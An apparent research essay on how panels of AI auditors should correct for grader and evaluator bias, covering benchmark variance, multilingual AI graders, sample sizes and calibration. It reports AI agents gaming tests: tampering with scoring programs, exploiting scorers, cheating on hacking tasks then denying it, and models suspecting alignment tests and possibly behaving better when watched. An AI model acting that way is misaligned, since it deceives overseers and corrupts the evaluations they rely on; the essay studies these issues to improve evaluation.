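On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The gap in their scores came from limits on the length of the model's answers and from the code that extracted the final number. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two gave basic instructions.

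Applying a single correction to each institute's scores would have hardly helped. In the first GSM8K results, Singapore scored 3.8 points below the three institutes' average, the UK 1.1 above and the US 2.7 above. Removing those differences from the SQuAD2.0 scores leaves the institutes 9.1 points apart instead of 9.4. After Singapore fixed its code, the same correction would have made its GSM8K score too high. Two benchmarks and three institutes are far too few to estimate how much evaluators' biases vary between settings, but the example shows that an evaluator's difference from the others can be specific to one test.

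Later work on hacking tasks varied the set-up more systematically. The UK, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on Cybench (40 hard tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones), with ten attempts per task. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and analysed the results with a hierarchical statistical model. Seah and colleagues report no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. An auditor who habitually used a high temperature would therefore underrate the first model and score the second about right.

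The effect of a larger budget also depends on the test. On Cybench, one model ran out of tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly raised its success rate. By contrast, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. So an auditor with a small budget might get an accurate score on one test and a much too low score on another.

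The lack of effects on Cybench is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models solved so few of its tasks that a poorer set-up could not have lowered their scores much.

### How AI graders vary by language and type of harm

In the ten-language test, the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 responded to prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The prompts on intellectual property and crime, and most of those on privacy, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A third model graded the responses, and human annotators checked its grades.

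The AI grader disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages the figure was 5% or less. Disagreement also varied by type of harm. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every language where the institutes tested it except English, where privacy caused the most.

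Style was the most common reason. Many responses opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader often accepted them because of the warning. A grader with this weakness will be most lenient towards systems that warn a lot, and in the languages where they warn most.

Disagreement rates can't be used as corrections, though, because they have no direction. A grader that disagrees with people on 15% of responses could be 15 points too lenient, 15 points too strict, or right on average. The Japanese institute published enough detail to tell. These are its results for 400 AILuminate prompts per system:

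| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Unacceptable according to the AI grader | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Grader's bias in the unacceptable rate | −10.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Share of unacceptable responses it caught | 51% | 37% |

The grader never rejected a response that people accepted, but it failed to reject about half of the System 1 responses that people rejected and nearly two thirds of those from System 2.

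These figures allow a small test of whether a correction learned on one system works on another. Adding System 1's 10-point bias to the grader's result for System 2 gives an unacceptable rate of 12.8%, which is 5.3 points too high. The uncorrected score is slightly closer, at 4.8 points too low. Correcting for missed cases works better. If the grader catches 51% of unacceptable responses, its score of 2.8% corresponds to a true rate of 5.4%, which is 2.1 points too low. The bias changed mainly because System 2 gave fewer unacceptable responses for the grader to miss. The remaining error could be due to chance, since System 2 gave only 30 unacceptable responses.

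The annotators could see the grader's verdicts and knew which model they were judging. This may have made them agree with the grader more often, so its real bias could be larger.

Whether the grader overcounted or undercounted refusals depended on the language. In Japanese, it counted 67 refusals by System 1 where people counted 152. In Kiswahili, it counted significantly more refusals than people did. A single correction that raised the grader's refusal counts would have made them more accurate in Japanese but less accurate in Kiswahili.

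Agents were harder to grade. Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with people in nine languages. One grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. People failed the agent for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

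Other work suggests that AI graders' agreement with people also depends on the form of the question. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2024 study, apparently not of safety, in which GPT-4 graded text in several Indian languages. Its agreement with people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.49 when it chose the better of two answers but 0.31 when it scored each answer alone, with especially low agreement in Bengali and Odia. Safety audits mostly need answers scored alone. The review also lists studies that used AI graders without checking them against people.

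### When the human graders differ too

Both AI graders in the agent exercise were stricter than people in Mandarin, although they were more lenient in most other languages. Each institute annotated only one to three languages, so this reversal may have occurred because the Mandarin annotators were more lenient than the rest, not because the graders' bias changed sign. Two different graders showed the same reversal, which makes this explanation more plausible.

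Human annotators vary in how they judge responses. In one case from the ten-language test, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but the English annotator judged the answer too vague to act on, while the French annotator judged it detailed enough to be harmful. Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and one changed their mind on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so annotators could account for up to a fifth.

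In the agent exercise, Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. This overlap could help separate an annotator's strictness from a language's difficulty, but only if they graded independently and were as strict in their other languages as in English.

The institutes also shared much of their method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the ten-language test. Singapore led the testing, ran the models in all ten languages and wrote the annotation guide. Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote that part of the analysis, but didn't choose the models or define the measures. An error in the shared tools could skew the results in every language the same way, and comparing the institutes' results wouldn't reveal it.

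Neither exercise tested whether correcting an AI grader separately in each language gives better scores on new cases. Both used the human verdicts for their main results and reported the grader's errors as a finding. Their annotations could still be used as calibration cases for such a test.

### How many cases stand behind one score

Current safety tests spread their data thinly across settings.

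| Test | Cases behind one score | Runs of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-language test | 100 to 251 prompts per harm, for most languages | 1 |
| Agent test, leakage and fraud | 156 tasks per language and agent | 1 |
| Agent test, hacking | 40 or 79 tasks | 10 |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | 25 scenarios | 5 per variant |

For the better agent, which passes an average of 46% of the 156 tasks, the random error in one language's score is about 4 points. Splitting the tasks into fraud and leakage of sensitive information leaves about 80 in each group and raises the error to nearly 6 points. Many of the differences between languages are no larger than that.

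The result of a single run depends partly on luck. On Intercode, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The headline figure is the average cheating rate over 25 scenarios, which in late 2026 was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five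 times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The average over all the scenarios is precise enough to separate the best models from the worst, but the result for a single variant is not. Each variant is run five times, so the measured rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and an agent that cheats 10% of the time will usually show no cheating.

Five cases are also too few for most separate corrections. The pass/fail grader from earlier is wrong on 16% of items. Even if experts checked all five runs in each scenario, separate corrections would beat a single correction only if the grader's bias typically varied by more than 18 points between scenarios.

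### When more tasks don't help

Knowing how much each source of variation contributes would make it easier to decide where to spend effort. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate these contributions for tests of agents' capabilities, using about 30,000 recorded attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks, plus a second collection as a check. They treat the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work, as a separate source of variation. They do not include auditors or graders as sources, but the scaffold is one of the main things an auditor chooses.

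Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For t tasks and s scaffolds it is

**V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(ts)]**

where V is a variance. V(model × scaffold) measures how much some models benefit more than others from a particular scaffold. Adding tasks shrinks the second and last terms of the denominator but leaves this one unchanged.

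Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, the variance of the error from the choice of scaffolds on that test is about 5.5 times the variance of the real differences between models.

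These numbers are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two scaffolds is 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

Rankings are easier to get right than scores. If a scaffold raises every model's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same but every score is wrong. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This matters because safety decisions often depend on whether a score crosses a threshold.

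An auditor who runs 1,000 tasks in one set-up can get a precise result that another set-up would contradict. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. Several smaller audits may likewise reveal more than one large one, but checking this would require data in which several auditors test the same systems.

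### Which differences are bias?

Whether a difference in scores is bias depends on what the panel is trying to measure. Singapore's first GSM8K result was clearly biased, because its code failed to credit answers as intended. Fixing the code was better than subtracting an average error, since it removed the cause and brought the score within 0.2 points of the US result. An AI grader that overlooks harmful content that follows a warning is also biased.

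If two auditors judge the copyright case under the laws of different countries, the difference between their scores isn't bias. Averaging the scores produces a number that isn't right for either country, and correcting one score towards the other makes a correct score wrong.

Unequal effort is the hardest case to classify. The US team's higher SQuAD2.0 score is biased if the panel wants to know how the model performs with basic instructions, but the other two scores are biased if the panel wants to know how well the model can perform. OpenAI recommends that auditors state which kind of claim they are making. A comparison between systems needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, while a claim about what one system can do needs the strongest set-up a capable user might realistically have.

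OpenAI also asks auditors to run its models at least once in Codex, its own software for coding agents. A common baseline makes results easier to compare and prevents some underestimates. But all the auditors would also be using a component that the developer built, so any distortion from it would be a shared bias.

Auditors may also share a bias if systems can recognise tests. The evaluation group Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores could lead to restrictions. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. If a system behaves better whenever it suspects a test, every auditor's result could be too favourable.

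### The highest score or the average?

There is a good argument against averaging scores at all when auditors test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose three auditors test whether a system can break into a simulated network. It succeeds in 10%, 20% and 60% of attempts, and the third auditor used the best tools and the largest budget. The average of 30% is irrelevant to an attacker who can copy the third set-up. If the third result is valid, the system can succeed at least 60% of the time, and the lower scores only show that the other two auditors failed to bring out its full ability.

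Bias correction could make the results worse. The third auditor's scores look 30 points too high compared with the panel's average, and subtracting those 30 points would erase the most important finding.

One reason to average auditors' scores instead of taking the highest is that the highest score tends to rise by chance as more auditors test a system, making the system appear more dangerous. Suppose five equally good auditors each give a system 50 different tasks, and its true success rate is 50%. Each auditor's result has a random error of about 7 points, so the highest of the five will be about 8 points too high on average. With ten auditors, it will be about 11 points too high.

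Taking the highest score also favors lenient grading. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting the scoring. A panel that took the highest number without checking would have reported 13 hours, more than twice the corrected estimate.

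Repeated attempts raise the same problem within a single audit. If an automatic scorer wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, a system that can't do a task has an 18% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in ten tries. The risk is lower in hacking exercises where success means finding a secret string, because a wrong answer can't easily pass.

I would not treat these as rival rules for every score.

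Whether to use the mean or the worst result depends on the question. How often a system misbehaves in ordinary use is an average by definition, so the right target is the mean over realistic conditions. What a system can be made to do is a maximum, and the best-supported way to estimate it is to take the strongest set-up, read the transcripts of its successes, and run it again on new tasks. Its results on the new tasks will still reflect its ability, but not the luck that helped it come first.

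Reading the transcripts matters because cheating is common. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models in a UK test cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The US standards agency NIST searches transcripts for cheating with an automated tool and has people confirm each case it reports. NIST warns that the tool may still miss some cases, so even a checked maximum can be too high.

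## How should a panel of auditors choose its correction?

A panel with about 20 anchors in each setting should usually subtract one overall bias per auditor, or adjust only partly for differences between settings. Correcting each setting separately requires far more anchors. The choice also depends on whether the auditors share their biases and on how many responses the safety test covers.

A hypothetical panel of four auditors estimates how often an AI system responds unsafely in twelve settings. Each auditor has 20 anchors in every setting. The auditors' overall biases have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and each auditor's bias varies between settings with a spread (τ) of 5 points. The random error on one case has a variance of 0.16, or 1,600 in squared percentage points. The table shows the typical error that remains in one auditor's score for one setting.

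| Correction | Calculation with 20 anchors | Error, 20 anchors | Error, 200 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | √(64 + 25) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Per-setting | √(1,600/20) = √80 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Single | √(25 × 11/12 + 80/12) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Partial pooling | √(19 × 11/12 + 80/12) | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In the second column, 64 is the variance of the overall biases (8²), 25 is the variance between settings (5²), and 80 is the variance of the random error in an average over 20 anchors. A single correction adds only a twelfth as much random-error variance because it uses all 240 anchors.

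Partial pooling gives each setting's own average a weight of 25/(25 + 80), or 0.24. This reduces the 25 squared points of departure to 0.24 × 80, or 19.

Separate corrections break even at 1,600/25, or 64 anchors per setting. With 20 anchors, they are hardly better than making no correction. With 200, they are much better than a single correction, and partial pooling is slightly better still. But if all four auditors score the same anchors, 20 per setting requires 240 expert labels and 200 requires 2,400.

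Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar trade-off between a straight-line correction and a flexible neural network. With 100 anchors, the two had about the same error per item, and the straight line reproduced the spread of scores better. With 1,500 anchors, the network's average error per item was 0.32 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.36 for the straight line. Both brought the average score within 0.08 of the reference with either number of anchors, so a panel that reports only averages would gain little from the network. Morandi also gave the simulated judge a curved bias that no straight line can fit, which favoured the network.

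### From one auditor to the consensus

If the four auditors' biases and random errors are all independent, averaging their scores halves every error in the table. If the biases are identical, averaging reduces only the random error in the corrections. These are the consensus errors with 20 anchors:

| Correction | Independent biases | Identical biases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Per-setting | 4.5 | 4.5 |
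| Single | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Partial pooling | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Separate corrections beat a single one once the auditors share a bias, because the break-even point falls from 64 anchors to 16. Partial pooling does best if the panel treats its average as one evaluator and pools the average's errors across settings. Pooling each auditor's errors separately would leave 4.0 points of error instead of 3.4, because it gives too little weight to the departures that the auditors share.

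Real panels will be somewhere between these extremes, and their random errors may be correlated too. If the auditors tend to misjudge the same anchors, with a correlation of 0.5, separate corrections leave an error of 7.1 points even when the biases are independent, compared with 4.7 points with no correction.

All these figures depend on accurate anchors. If the experts' labels make every system look 5 points too safe, the best result in the left-hand column rises from 2.5 to 5.6 points.

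### When the choice makes little difference

The safety test has its own sampling error because it covers only some of the responses the system could give. If the true unsafe rate is 20%, the measured rate is typically off by 8 points with a sample of 25 responses, 4 points with 100, and 2 points with 400. When all the auditors grade the same responses, averaging their scores doesn't reduce this error.

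Adding it to the consensus errors for independent biases gives the totals below. These totals leave out the auditors' random errors on the new responses, which also shrink as the test grows.

| Responses per setting | None | Per-setting | Single | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

With 25 responses per setting, even the best correction lowers the error by only a tenth. The panel would reduce the error more by testing 100 responses without correction. If the biases are identical, though, correction is worthwhile even in the smallest test, where partial pooling lowers the error from 12.4 points to 8.7.

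If every setting has the same number of anchors, the choice between the three corrections makes no difference to the average over all twelve settings, because the separate and partially pooled corrections both average out to exactly the single correction. With 25 responses per setting and independent biases, any of the three lowers the error in that average from 4.7 points to 2.6.

### A procedure for choosing

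The panel can start by estimating τ from the variance of each auditor's twelve average errors, after subtracting the part due to random error. Here the expected variance is 105, of which 80 comes from random error. The remaining 25 is τ², so τ is 5.

With one auditor's data, the subtraction would give zero or a negative number in roughly a third of cases. Combining the four auditors lowers that chance to about 13%, if their spreads are similar and their random errors are independent.

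The calculation is therefore worth repeating for other plausible values of τ. If τ were 2 points, a single correction and partial pooling would both leave about 3.2 points per auditor. If τ were 10 points, a single correction would leave 9.9, separate corrections 8.9 and partial pooling 6.9. A panel doesn't need a better estimate of τ if it would choose the same correction at every plausible value.

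The next step is to compare the options on anchors that were not used to estimate them. Suppose the panel uses cross-validation, holding out a fifth of its anchors at a time. A rough calculation suggests the single correction would beat separate corrections by about 70 squared points, more than twice the standard error. Partial pooling would beat the single correction by about 5 squared points, which is no more than the standard error of that difference.

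This panel should therefore keep the single correction. If partial pooling is better, the panel gives up only about half a point per auditor. With 200 anchors per setting, the expected gain from pooling would be about five times its standard error, so the panel should switch to partial pooling.

Before it sees the comparison, the panel should decide how large a gain would justify a more complicated method, because that threshold is partly a matter of judgement. The National Hurricane Center set its thresholds in advance when it chose experimental models for its forecasters in 2010–14, as Brown, Nance and colleagues describe in *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches*. For storm tracks, the main guideline was an improvement of 3% to 4% over the previous year's best models. The center's own track errors were falling by about that much each year, so a model with a smaller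 gain might soon have been out of date.

Each candidate model had to forecast two or three past seasons using one fixed version. The evaluators then compared it with the existing models on the same cases and finished before the next season's peak. The guidelines left some room for judgement, since a model could also qualify by beating the others especially often, even if its average gain was small.

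An audit panel could require a more complicated correction to lower the error by at least 5% and by at least twice the standard error of the difference. Setting these thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values.

### Hold out whole systems and whole test rounds

The comparison is useful only if the held-out anchors differ from the others in the same way that future cases will. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises first deciding what will be new when a method is used, and then splitting the data by that unit. A panel that will audit new AI systems should hold out whole systems. If the prompts, guidelines or annotators change from one round of testing to the next, it should hold out whole rounds.

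To see how a random split misleads, suppose the panel has 200 anchors per setting, 100 from each of two AI systems. An auditor's bias in a setting also varies between systems, with a standard deviation of 8 points, perhaps because one system's long warnings make its answers seem safer. The panel estimates the corrections from 80 random anchors per system and checks them on the other 20 from each.

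| Correction | Error per auditor, according to the random split | Error per auditor on a new system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Single | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Per-setting | 3.2 | 10.3 |

The random split makes separate corrections look more than twice as accurate as a single correction, but they are less accurate on a new system. They are fitted to the auditor's errors on these two systems in each setting, and the held-out anchors come from the same two systems. The only error left in the random split is the random error from 160 anchors, which is √(1,600/160), or 3.2 points. A new system increases the squared error by 64 squared points for its own effect on the auditor and by 32 for the old systems' effects, which the correction wrongly carries over.

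Holding out each system in turn would show an error of 9.7 points for the single correction and 12.0 for separate ones. That ranking is right, but the second figure is too high because each correction comes from only one system. Two systems are also too few for a reliable comparison. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that repetition can't correct a split made at the wrong unit, so repeating the random split a thousand times wouldn't help the panel.

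Ecologists have measured the same problem. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) used satellite tracking to model where 43 elk in Alberta chose to go. When the recorded positions were split at random, so that every elk appeared in both the training and test data, the model seemed outstanding. When the split held out all the positions of some elk, its performance was clearly lower and much more variable.

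In a separate simulation of related species by Roberts and colleagues, random splits selected the right model only 12% to 18% of the time, and usually selected one that was too complicated. The best method, a regression that allowed for the relationships between species, selected the right model 60% of the time. A panel that splits its anchors at random can likewise expect to lean towards corrections that are too detailed.

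Hurricane forecasters hold out whole seasons for testing. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts with PRIME*, Bhatia, Nolan and colleagues predicted the biases of four intensity models from the state of the storm and its surroundings. They tested the method on each year from 2011 to 2015 after fitting it to the other four years. Even whole years may not be independent of their neighbours, so *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* (2024) tries to keep adjacent years in the same group.

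Holding out large groups can pose a harder problem than the panel will usually face. If only one system in the archive was tested in Swahili, holding it out leaves no Swahili anchors for estimating a correction. The result then shows how well the panel handles a new system in an unfamiliar language. Roberts and colleagues recommend groups no larger than necessary, with similar conditions in each.

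### Corrections that go stale

An upgrade can change a bias enough to make the old correction harmful. In the real-time Atlantic forecasts that Bhatia and colleagues studied, those from a specialised hurricane model, HWFI, were on average 4.4 knots too strong at three days. When its developers reran the 2015 version on storms from earlier seasons, the forecasts were 1.2 knots too weak. Subtracting the old bias from the new version would have made them 5.6 knots too weak. The two samples aren't identical, but Bhatia and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in the cases that appeared in both. Error predictions based on the reruns were also better in almost every comparison.

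AI graders change in less predictable ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three AI models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of a pool of 300 proposals, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

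A correction for the average would have handled only the first of these changes well, and even there it would have left most of the changes to individual scores in place. Zhang and Yang propose rescoring a fixed set of anchors whenever the grader changes, which takes about 200 calls to the model, and then choosing one of three responses:

| What the anchors show | What to do |
|---|---|
| All scores have moved by a similar amount | Estimate a new correction |
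| Cases have changed order more than they do when the same version scores them twice | Rescore every case, or keep the old grader |
| Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new grader |

The rule also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models. But Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing some of the data, and the proposals are very different from safety tests. Estimates from the anchors can also get the size of a change wrong. GPT-5.5 scored more strictly than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, but by 0.73 on the wider pool.

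If scores move between rounds, the panel also has to work out whether the grader or the tested system has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled cases. A change in the tested system can't affect those scores, so if they move, the grader has changed. If a warning about the system comes at about the same time, the method attributes it to the grader, because the evidence against the system is no longer reliable.

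Li's method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs of a test with a real version change, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, which is the usual practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A panel that checks its anchors continuously therefore needs a test designed for repeated checks, while one that checks at a few fixed times can use an ordinary test with a stricter threshold.

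However, rescoring a fixed set of anchors will not reveal when a grader agrees less with people on new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift, and it can happen even if the grader hasn't changed.

The safeguard is to label some of the new system's own responses. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether the old correction is still right on average for each new system. If it is, they reuse it; otherwise they recalibrate or decline to report a level. In their trial, a correction learned on one system passed this check for three others and failed for a system designed to be unhelpful. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people.

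Passing the check is weak evidence when there are few labels. With 20 new labels in a setting, the hypothetical panel's estimate of an auditor's remaining bias has a standard error of 9 points, so the panel could easily miss a 10-point change. It would need about 125 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a change that size. With 240 labels across all twelve settings, it could detect an overall change of about 7 points but would probably miss a change confined to Swahili.

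Checking a new grader takes less work than checking a new system, because the old labels still apply. The panel could therefore rescore its anchors after every grader update and reserve new expert labeling for new systems.

### Choosing the correction after seeing the results

Analysts who can choose between reasonable corrections can make a system look safer without changing any data. In the hypothetical panel with independent biases, the consensus in a setting typically differs by about 5 points between a single correction and separate corrections. Reporting the lower result in every setting makes the unsafe rate about 2 points too low on average, even though neither correction is biased. If analysts must make one choice for all twelve settings, the overall average is the same either way, but they can still choose the correction that brings one important setting below its limit.

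Registering the analysis in advance is the usual remedy, but it works poorly if analysts have already been able to try the analysis out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that anyone can run a released model and revise the analysis after seeing the results, as often as they like. It proposes committing to the analysis before the next model exists. A panel could likewise publish its correction rule before it gets access to the system it will audit.

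The rule should include everything that could change the corrected score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the prompts, the model's version and settings, the planned analysis and the full set of comparisons. An audit panel also needs to say which anchors it will use, which groups it will hold out, what it will do if an auditor is missing, and when it will recalibrate.

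A panel may need to amend its plan. Zhang and Yang logged 17 amendments to theirs, each before they saw the results it would affect. If a panel changes its correction after seeing the results, it should also publish the score under the original rule.

### Auditors who adjust to the formula

Unlike a weather model whose output forecasters correct, an auditor knows about the correction and can offset it. Suppose an auditor's unsafe rates have been 8 points too high, and the panel plans to subtract 8. An auditor who wants the original figure to stand can add another 8 points to the reported rate, and the corrected rate will still be 8 points too high.

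Anchors that auditors can recognise are a greater risk. An auditor who wants the developer to hire it again could score the anchors harshly and everything else accurately. If the auditor's unsafe rate is 20 points too high on the anchors, the panel will subtract 20 points from its accurate scores elsewhere. This lowers the four-auditor average by 5 points and makes the system look safer, though nothing looks wrong in the auditor's raw scores.

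To prevent this, the panel can mix anchors in with ordinary responses and replace them regularly. It should publish the method in advance but keep each auditor's current correction private until all the scores are in. It can also compare each auditor's scores with the others', separately for anchors and ordinary responses. An auditor who is unusually strict only on anchors has probably recognised them.

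Developers can adjust too, by training or selecting systems that score well with a particular grader. Landesberg and Narayan warn that graders often give higher scores to longer, more elaborate answers, so the highest-scoring system may not be the best one. Zhang and Yang looked for a related effect by revising proposals over six rounds against one grader, and found no moderate or large gain specific to that grader. Training a system against a grader would optimize for its scores far more strongly than six rounds of revision, so a panel should keep some graders and anchors that the developer has never seen.

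### When the average hides an alarming result

Suppose the four auditors report unsafe rates of 12%, 15%, 10% and 43% in one setting, and the limit is 18%. The plain average is 20%, which is over the limit. If the panel's corrections lower it by 4 points, the system passes at 16%. The fourth auditor may have a large bias, but may also have found a way to break the system's safeguards that the others missed. When auditors test what a system can be made to do, the highest valid result matters more than the average.

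Averaging over settings can also hide a problem. Li simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline at any of three sampling rates, while monitoring each topic separately detected it at all three.

The panel should therefore publish every auditor's raw score in every setting beside the corrected average. It should also agree to review the transcripts whenever a raw score is unusually high, whatever the corrected average is. Four auditors and twelve settings produce 48 scores to check. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, flagging those more than two standard deviations above their expected level would produce about one false alarm per audit. A limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm in about one audit in 16. The lower limit seems better for serious harms, because missing a real failure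 is much worse than reading some transcripts unnecessarily.

The corrected average also needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals calculated from uncorrected grader scores missed the true value in all 50 of their runs. With a single correction, independent biases and 100 responses per setting, the hypothetical panel's typical error is 4.8 points. The 95% interval around its corrected average of 16% then runs from about 7% to 25%, so the panel can't establish that the system is below the 18% limit.

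Fiedler adds that a report should name the correction, give the number of calibration cases, state whether systems share the same calibration, and give the grader's error rates for each system. If those rates are high or differ between systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction with the most favourable result.
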